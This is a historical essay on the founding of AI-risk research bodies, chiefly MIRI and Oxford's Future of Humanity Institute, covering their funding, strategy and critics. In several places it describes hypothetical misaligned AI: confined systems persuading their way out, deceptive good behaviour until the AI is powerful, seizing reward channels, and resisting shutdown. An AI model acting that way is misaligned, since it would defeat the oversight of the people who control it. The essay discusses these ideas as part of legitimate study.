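# The founding of dedicated research organisations on catastrophic risk from advanced AI

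## What these organisations study, and why people thought separate ones were needed

Since 2000, researchers and donors have founded organisations whose stated purpose is to study or reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills or permanently disempowers humanity. One of the first was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and AI was one of several subjects it studied. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) dates the start of formal work on the problem to the 2000s and treats nearly everything earlier as speculation. Companies, more nonprofits and government institutes came later.

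Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes extinction, as well as a future in which people survive but can never regain control of their own affairs. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for any harm on a global scale, including harm from which humanity would recover, such as a pandemic that killed one person in ten.

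Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, separates extinction from lesser catastrophes using a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose one nuclear war kills 99 per cent of humanity and another kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the wars was greater, because extinction also prevents every later generation. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people are alive at a time for another billion years, there will be at least 10^16 lives. On that count, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Readers who give no weight to people not yet born will reject this figure, but they still have reason to worry about the people alive today.

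Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, however it is built. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Those could be anyone's goals, so an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator.

### The worry before the organisations

The argument behind most of this work comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make,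 provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good kept returning to that condition. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes a 1959 passage in which Good already expected either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on the aims people gave the machines. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that discussion should begin at once because the consequences were so large, even if the machines were unlikely to arrive early, and he hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. He also warned that an off switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

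The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a larger audience with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had left out the most disturbing consequences, and he named human extinction as one possibility. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He compared it to a prisoner under house arrest whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find a piece of "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge argued that building strict rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would build the unrestricted version. He thought competition would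 also prevent governments from stopping the process, but that people could still influence the conditions under which it began.

By then, a body of roughly the kind Good wanted existed for a different technology. K. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book on hypothetical machines that would build products atom by atom. The institute aimed to advance the technology and to prevent accidents, misuse and arms races. Drexler suggested precautions such as sealed laboratories, and factories that could make only approved products. The institute held research conferences from 1989 and awarded prizes.

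The Foresight Institute also gave people interested in AI a place to meet. In the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom explains that his 2002 paper grew out of a talk at one of its gatherings. The first post on the institute's blog, in May 2000, announced a paper on designing an AI that could rewrite its own source code. The precedent is mixed, though. Drexler had described swarms of self-copying machines running out of control, the "gray goo" problem, and by the institute's own account this kept many scientists from taking the proposals seriously. The institute's *1989*, a history written some forty years after the founding, still calls self-reproducing systems "the frontier".

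### The case for separate bodies

The simplest argument for separate organisations was that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. Bostrom noted in 2002 that little systematic work existed, and in 2013 he used counts of academic papers to show that existential risk was studied less than topics he thought less important. One economic explanation is that safety from extinction is a public good. Everyone enjoys it whether or not they paid, so a producer cannot charge for it, and even a large country that paid the full cost would get only a small part of the benefit. Most of the beneficiaries do not exist yet and cannot pay.

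Neglect matters because an extra researcher achieves more when few others are working on the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of the number of researchers lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Adding one researcher to a field of 10 then lowers the risk by log₂(11/10), or about 0.14 of a percentage point, while adding one to a field of 1,000 lowers it by log₂(1,001/1,000), or about 0.0014 of a point. The same person would therefore reduce the risk roughly 95 times as much in the smaller field.

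That factor of 95 depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. One is that the first few researchers make the largest gains. If useful work needs a group of fifty who can check one another, the eleventh person adds nothing. The other is that only 10 people work in the field. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that most work relevant to existential safety also bears on smaller safety problems, so researchers tend to describe it in those terms. If 990 people are already doing relevant research under another name, the correct headcount is 1,000.

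Early work can also become obsolete. If research done decades ahead has one chance in a hundred of applying to the systems people eventually build, 0.14 falls to 0.0014 and the early researcher has no advantage left. This is a real possibility, since Burden reports that Yudkowsky considers most of his own work from before 2002 obsolete.

Good's condition also implies a deadline. If the first superintelligent machine can resist correction, people need a working method of control before they switch it on. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short statement of the Singularity Institute's position, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues thought the time might be very short, because an AI with humanlike ability at AI research could reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. They admitted that the speed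 was hard to estimate, since each improvement helps the machine find others while the easy ones run out. If progress were slow enough, engineers could develop controls on one generation of systems and apply them to the next. A deadline is a reason to start early, but an existing computer science department with a grant could have done that.

Bostrom observed in 2002 that people manage most dangers by trial and error, and that they have had plenty of practice with epidemics, wars and car accidents. They watch what happens, limit the damage and prevent a repeat. This does not work for an existential catastrophe, because there is no second attempt.

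How much this matters depends on whether smaller failures come first and whether they teach the right lesson. Critch and Krueger give the example of self-driving cars. A solution to the cars' safety problems might carry over to far more powerful systems, or it might not, leaving engineers with a false sense of security. Yudkowsky and colleagues were more pessimistic because they thought an unsafe AI might deliberately behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

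Bostrom saw that the same reasoning also counts against the organisations. Few institutions can get precautions right the first time, and poor imitations of precautions can do harm, for instance by exaggerating a speculative threat to justify aggression or an oppressive security bureaucracy. An organisation that guards against an event that can happen only once also has no record of successes to show its donors, who must judge it by its papers and people.

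Unlike the arguments above, the argument about incentives does require a new organisation. Universities reward publishable results in recognised disciplines, and Bostrom predicted in 2013 that new money for existential risk would drift towards minor risks that some established community could study with familiar methods. Something similar had happened to Drexler when US federal funding for nanotechnology went largely to materials science and nanoscale devices. According to Critch and Krueger, computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their inventions might do, and AI risk's origins in science fiction put some academics off. Companies reward products, and a firm that spends money on protecting the whole world cannot charge everyone who benefits. If Vinge was right about competition, the firm also falls behind its rivals.

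That claim is too broad. Oxford housed Bostrom's institute from 2005, and companies have a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research, since a product that ignores its instructions sells badly. The gap is narrower than the founders sometimes implied. It consists of work that benefits only outsiders or later generations, or that might lead to advice not to release a product. Founders of new nonprofits in 2026 had further reasons for staying outside the companies.

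### Was it too early?

For a long time, many AI researchers thought it was too early to work on the safety of advanced AI, and they had a good case. Safety engineers need a system to study. Aviation safety grew out of aircraft that people could fly, crash and take apart, but in 2000 nobody could say what an advanced AI would consist of. Researchers had to guess, and a wrong guess could make years of work useless.

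Past predictions about AI gave little reason for confidence in early research. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. The theorists of the 2000s mostly pictured future AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. From 2012 the field turned to large neural networks, which learn from examples, and later to language models, which learn by predicting text. Burden doubts that a generally intelligent system has to be a maximiser of the kind those theorists pictured. Premature work can also damage a subject's reputation, as speculation about gray goo did for nanotechnology. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to civilisation very seriously, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Even Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded in 2010 that it would become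 easier to learn how to reduce the risk as advanced AI came closer.

They replied that the date was uncertain in both directions. Past overconfidence about AI did not show that AI would never succeed, and it was reasonable to prepare for an intermediate date as well as a distant one because so much was at stake. In the meantime, they favoured work whose benefits would compound.

The philosopher Toby Ord developed this idea further in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project. He accepted the objection, which he called nearsightedness, that the further off a danger is, the more likely effort is to be misdirected. But some work is less valuable if done late. A field is easier to steer before it has settled on a direction. Training and recruitment take years and then multiply what everyone else can do. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before,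 so adding many researchers late cannot make up the lost time. Ord recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into choosing a direction, improving skills and building up the field.

Later events gave both sides some support. Much of the early technical writing aged badly, as the critics would have expected, but recruitment went better. Burden describes the attention that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and advances in neural networks attracted as a rallying cry for talent and money. Because the two coincided, nobody can tell how much the book did alone. The advances also gave safety researchers models to experiment on. The objection that such research is premature has little force against tests on existing models, but it still counts against detailed theories about machines far more advanced than any yet built.

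### University, nonprofit, company or government

Founders who accepted the case for a separate organisation still had to choose its legal structure, which determines much about how it later develops. These are the usual arrangements, though individual organisations depart from them.

| Form | Who pays | Who hires | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Research funders and private donors, through the university | The university, under its own rules | The university, or the faculty above the centre |
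| Independent nonprofit | Donors and foundations, sometimes clients | The director, answerable to a board | The board; in practice also a dominant donor |
| Company | Investors and customers | Management | The board and shareholders; management can disband a team |
| Government institute | Taxpayers, through a ministry's budget | Officials, under public-service rules | A minister or the legislature |

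A university centre gains academic standing, libraries and students. It is seldom a separate legal entity, so the university employs its staff and holds its donations. A director can have the money to hire someone but lack the university's permission. Appointments and promotions also bring back the pressure to publish in a recognised discipline, a pressure that separate organisations were meant to escape.

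An independent nonprofit can study a subject that no discipline recognises and can hire people without degrees, but it is vulnerable to losing its income. It also matters a great deal whether donors give unrestricted funding, which the organisation can spend as it judges best, or tie each grant to a project. If one donor supplies most of the budget, that donor's decision not to renew can close the organisation even if its board never votes to do so.

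Companies can raise far more money than charities, and safety staff at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, can study those models before anyone outside sees them. But the company's managers decide what the staff may publish and can move them to other work. Some founders have tried to reduce the influence of profit by registering their company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit US company whose charter also names a public purpose. The charter lets directors weigh that purpose against returns, though investors still supply the money.

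A government institute doesn't need donors or sales, and it can handle secret information and advise ministers directly. But public pay scales make it hard to compete with companies for staff. Its risk of closure depends partly on how it was created. A minister can close an institute that an earlier minister set up by decision, while one created by statute usually lasts until the legislature changes the law, though it can lose funding much sooner.

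## The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, according to MIRI's own history. By 2026 the institute's staff were campaigning to stop the development of superintelligence.

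The change of purpose took about three years. The institute already stated on its early tax forms that its mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and Yudkowsky published the long document *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. Some time between 2000 and 2003, he gave up the idea that a superintelligence would follow human morality of its own accord. The institute then shifted most of its research to safety, though its staff still hoped to build a superintelligence themselves. They began work on Flare, a programming language for AI, in 2001 and dropped it in 2003.

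### Friendly AI

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably benefits humanity. The institute's argument starts from an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The agent takes whichever action it calculates has the highest expected score. If it is far more capable than people, it will get the outcome its function ranks highest, and nobody will be able to stop it. The things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, so a function written without great care will probably rank some terrible outcome first.

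The obvious remedy is to give the AI human goals before it improves itself beyond anyone's control. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used evidence from moral psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. They recommended "ideal preference" theories, which aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, rather than what they ask for now. Yudkowsky had outlined one such proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004.

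Yudkowsky considered the problem technical because a computer runs the mathematics of a design, not the English description of it. One of his examples was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Yudkowsky pointed out that the equations describe an agent that would seize control of the channel through which its rewards arrive, although the English description, an agent that learns from experience and tries to earn rewards, sounds harmless. By Yudkowsky's account, Hutter agreed after some discussion. Yudkowsky wanted the institute to train people who could find such faults before anyone switched the machine on.

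Yudkowsky did not think that confining an AI would be enough to make it safe. In 2002 he twice played a confined AI, with another person as gatekeeper, and both gatekeepers let him out. Two games are weak evidence about real security, but they showed that a persuasive human can sometimes get out, as Vinge expected a confined superintelligence would.

### Finding people and money outside academia

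Yudkowsky lacked a professor's access to students, colleagues and research councils, so he recruited through a mailing list. In April 2003 he told its members that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. Tyler Emerson became director in 2004, and in February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, close to Silicon Valley's investors.

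One of them, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, matched other people's donations up to $100,000 the following winter. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists his foundation and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, among the donors who have given at least $500,000. Many of the other donors on the list made their money in software or cryptocurrency, and the list includes no government research funder. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn praised the institute's annual conference as a place to spread its ideas. He also wanted the institute to develop practical safeguards, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

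The conference was the Singularity Summit, which the institute started at Stanford in 2006 with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil and held every year until 2012. *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 essay by someone who had followed the institute since 2005, describes the summit as the institute's main publicity. Talks by well-known scientists and inventors made the institute look serious, but the speakers discussed whatever technology interested them. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who spoke in 2010, founded the AI company DeepMind that year.

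Yudkowsky's blog posts brought in more of the people the institute wanted. From 2006 he wrote a long series on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of it. One reply to the essay *The Singularity Wars* explains that his earlier writing on technology had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so he first gathered readers around good reasoning and brought them back to AI later. The essay's author agreed that this worked very well as recruitment, but thought it had distracted the institute from reducing the risk.

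The institute then gave up most of its outreach. Late in 2012 it turned its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. It sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and took its present name the following month.

From 2013 to 2018 MIRI concentrated on mathematics. It invited researchers from various backgrounds to workshops, and its MIRIx programme paid for groups elsewhere to run their own. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) describes Paul Christiano developing a result from a November 2012 workshop. The result used probabilities to get round part of a classical limit on what a formal system can express about its own truths. MIRI cared about such limits because an AI that rewrites itself must judge whether to trust a successor whose decisions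 it cannot predict in detail. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a theory of "logical induction", a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

### Karnofsky's critique

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and he soon met people who thought the institute deserved support. He replied briefly in GiveWell (2010) that the risks from AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In May 2012 he gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted on LessWrong so that the institute's supporters would see it.

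Karnofsky first supposed that the institute had built a superintelligent agent and written a proof that the agent's utility function was Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most able people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The programmers might have encoded their values wrongly, or correctly encoded values that turned out to be catastrophic, or given the agent a faulty model of the world. The plan also allowed no trial run, and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

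Karnofsky also thought that the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The tool then displays the answer and the reasons for it, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the second one either way. A superintelligent tool could then help people design a safe agent, which might make all the earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary.

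His remaining objection was that the institute had prepared for one very specific future. Specialised AI might change the world so much that a theory from 2012 would no longer apply, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet. Programmers might also make an AI helpful while making it intelligent, since they already judged programs such as Apple's Siri by their usefulness. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem irrelevant or meaningless. The institute's work would then have no effect, or if it had any, probably a harmful one, because it encouraged people to build agents.

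Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation that did not depend on these arguments. He saw no impressive endorsements of its views, and he thought its best-known backers, Thiel and Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with it. The staff appeared to believe that they reasoned better than other people, but they had no commercial success, major prize or clear invention to support this. Nor had they committed to goals that would show whether they were failing. They spent most of their time on LessWrong, rationality training and other activities with little connection to AI. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget, and had never explained the matter to his satisfaction.

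Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected this reasoning and noted that Yudkowsky did too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to set their money aside for other organisations.

### The replies and the reforms

Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools by arguing that asking a human adds little safety if no human can check the answer. For example, if a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that it will produce a protein that cures cancer, but no human can check how the protein will fold, the user has to trust the prediction. Programmers could require the tool to make its plans understandable, but then it would be selecting its output partly for its effect on the reader. He also pointed out that much software acts without asking anyone, including stability control in cars and high-frequency trading programs.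 He thought either design needed the same specialists to find the faults in its mathematics.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in 2011, added that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection, arguing that a programmer who ignored ordinary caution in a race for power would also ignore any theory that slowed the project down, so the sensible response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. MIRI's leaders reached much the same conclusion about a decade later.

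Muehlhauser answered the charge that the institute was betting on one future by saying that it wanted to train experts who could tell which research would stay relevant. This aim was more modest than developing one correct theory, but it also gave donors less to check.

He conceded most of the criticism of the organisation, including that its arguments were often vague and that it had hardly tried to get endorsements. Two former employees had stolen the money. The institute had won judgments ordering them to repay it, and at least three members of staff now checked the accounts regularly. He defended LessWrong by arguing that a Friendly AI team would need a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had to build a community to find either.

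In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser was harsher about the institute than Karnofsky. He recalled that when he took over, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

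Karnofsky acknowledged that Muehlhauser's reforms had begun before the critique. The rationality training was also already becoming a separate organisation by then. After the critique, the institute sold the Summit and concentrated on mathematics. Karnofsky later wrote that MIRI had improved its operations, particularly by becoming more focused.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. In 2016 he wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that in 2012 he had wrongly assumed AI researchers knew of strong arguments against the institute and had not bothered to publish them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he gathered that most had little interest in risks from advanced AI or feared looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing them.

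The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also surprised him. He thought its message was very close to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. He found their criticisms unconvincing, and none used his argument about tools. He had also learned about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and now thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. By 2016 he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

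Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, or roughly $14 million in all. By comparison, MIRI's largest fundraiser as of 2015 raised $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares, 2015).

Although Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger, Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's approach to it had changed much less. Open Philanthropy made the first grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's technical work, which its advisers had reviewed. Before the 2017 grant, it received one very favourable outside review of the work on logical induction. It remained sceptical of the research overall, but thought there was a real chance that it would prove extremely valuable.

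### From research to a public campaign

In 2017 MIRI's leaders began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They added research that relied more on engineering. Cryptocurrency donors, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, helped pay for the expansion. In 2018 MIRI's leaders decided to keep new results private by default because they feared helping others build dangerous AI sooner.

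Secrecy worsened the lack of feedback that Karnofsky had complained about, because outsiders could not check work they had not seen. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader was still asking for a rough account of the undisclosed projects, what they had cost and whether they had achieved anything. A staff member replied that the secrecy policy was not the reason MIRI published no full list of its outputs and spending. That may be so, but donors still cannot tell what several years of research produced.

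By 2020 the leadership no longer expected the existing research, at MIRI or elsewhere, to succeed in time. MIRI (2025) reports spending $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and $5.4 million in 2022, after it had scaled back. In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT late that year, and extinction from AI became a subject that politicians would discuss. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) calls this "a glimmer of hope". MIRI made public communication and policy its main work, and Malo Bourgon replaced Nate Soares, who became president, as chief executive. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba,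 2024) states the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited for technical ability would be good at politics.

MIRI's largest effort of this kind was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the economist Ben Bernanke endorsed the book, support of a kind the institute had lacked in 2012. Their endorsements made the warning more credible but did not cover MIRI's earlier mathematics. Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book.

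By late 2025 about seven people worked on communications, and a separate governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI reports that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, though this is a second-hand account of private conversations. MIRI says it is not yet clear how much action will follow.

Donors have continued to support MIRI under its new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money, well short of a $6 million target. Early in 2026 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves. MIRI still supports a little alignment research, but it holds that all AI development should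 stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its researchers say they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

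### Did it fail?

MIRI says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It failed by the standard of its founding mission. It never built a Friendly AI, and the companies that build the most capable systems do not use its theory to make them safe. Karnofsky's prediction that the theory would prove irrelevant has held up better than his hope that AI would remain a tool.

Its record in building the field is much better. *Practically-A-Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how AI safety began as the preoccupation of a few eccentrics in the early 2000s and grew into a respectable field, with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. MIRI was paying people to work on alignment when almost nobody else was, and LessWrong gave interested readers somewhere to meet. But Bostrom was working on the same danger at Oxford, and his book reached many people the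 institute had not, so some of this growth would probably have happened without MIRI. The attention also did some harm by MIRI's own standards. Hassabis and Legg were already interested in advanced AI when they spoke at its Summit, and they went on to build the kind of company that MIRI now wants governments to stop.

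## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

While Yudkowsky was recruiting through a mailing list, Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The two knew each other from the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom had an academic position, but he had no money to hire anyone.

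Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wrote books about the future. According to Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), the philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. Staff later told a story in which Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors, but Bostrom says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then. A small part of it went to the institute, enough to employ a few people for three years.

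Bostrom wanted a place where researchers could spend all their time on large questions about humanity's future. Anders Sandberg (2024) explains in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that such places are rare because academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. The institute began with none of these. Bostrom looked for people who could work on problems that had no settled method. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic forms. In return, they accepted temporary contracts and an ugly office building. But they were still Oxford employees, so they had to follow the faculty's rules on appointments and spending.

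### Research that paid the bills

For its first few years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, including Sandberg. Their first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of a European Union programme on human enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's abilities. They took the ethics of enhancement seriously, but Sandberg admits they also used the project to make time for questions that interested them more.

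The institute's staff did some research only to bring in money or to fit in with the academics around them. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so a candidate's work had to make sense to them. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the staff produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books, on rather scattered subjects. An insider quoted by Sandberg explained that, without enough private donations, the staff had to apply for academic grants, which obliged them to do less relevant work. The insider worried that donors would hold that work against the institute, making it depend on grants even more. These years fit Bostrom's later prediction that such money would drift towards established disciplines.

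The staff studied catastrophic risks alongside the enhancement work. In 2008 they held a conference on these risks, where AI was one of several topics and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. Researchers on different catastrophic risks had mostly worked separately, and Sandberg considers the conference a milestone in bringing them together as an academic community. That year Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković also published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarian government and advanced nanotechnology.

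### *Superintelligence* and the turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest, and he published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. His colleagues had meanwhile wound down most of their work on enhancement. They had come to think AI and other catastrophic risks were more urgent, and the academic debate about enhancement had settled into a few fixed positions.

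Much of the book's argument rests on two theses that Bostrom had set out in a 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a machine need not become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, greater ability and protection against being switched off.

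Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is a machine with the goal of improving a paperclip factory's output. If it can improve itself, it will, because a more intelligent machine can make more paperclips. It also needs material, so it converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. A machine could do this without any hostility to people if its goal took no account of them. The example shows why designers cannot count on intelligence alone to make such a machine safe, though it does not show that anyone will build one.

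Eric Drexler, who had joined Bostrom's staff in 2011, disputed part of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many tasks do not need an agent with its own goals, and that companies were more likely to build collections of specialised AI services. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over the world. He thought it a little harsh to call Bostrom's forecast a mistake, since there was hardly any relevant AI to study when Bostrom made it. Companies have since put much effort into building agents, which counts against Drexler's forecast more than Baum's.

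Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, as did Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI. In 2015 the institute's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, which funded its first grants largely with money from Musk. Ough suggests that Bostrom's vivid description of advanced AI may also have had the unwelcome effect of making people like Altman more alert to its power. Nobody can measure that effect, but the vivid description also attracted the institute's donors.

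The first technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, arrived in 2011 and 2012 respectively, while Bostrom was still writing his book. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke and participants received an early manuscript of the book. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied whether people could confine an AI and use it only to answer questions, a more formal treatment of the problem behind Yudkowsky's role-playing games. Many AI practitioners doubted that such work contained any real science, so the staff began to publish at AI conferences. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau presented a paper on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption.

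Jan Leike, who spent time at the institute, later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers of large language models came to rely on it. Leike's work on this practical method, which had little in common with the theoretical machines in Bostrom's book, is among the clearest cases of someone from the institute affecting how companies build AI.

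Bostrom's staff also came to think that technical solutions would not be enough, because a developer in a hurry might not use them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can trade safety for speed, and has a reason to do so if the winner takes everything. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to Oxford to start a programme on AI governance, the study of rules and institutions that might control how people develop and use AI. His group published a research agenda, studied China's AI industry and proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would share extreme profits from AI widely. The group became the institute's largest team.

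### A grant that depended on hiring

The Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift created, gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to Sandberg. It added £1.2 million for a programme on future technologies from 2012 to 2014. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research into whether insurers create a shared risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg found that work useful, though not a natural fit. Private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. Together these sources supplied about £4.2 million in the institute's first decade.

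Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and in 2018 offered up to £13.3 million over three years. The 2018 grant, the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, was worth up to £4.4 million a year, about 24 times the Martin School's early support. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes an initial commitment of £6 million, with further money earmarked for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* page later put the amount committed at $12.25 million, or £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of the time.

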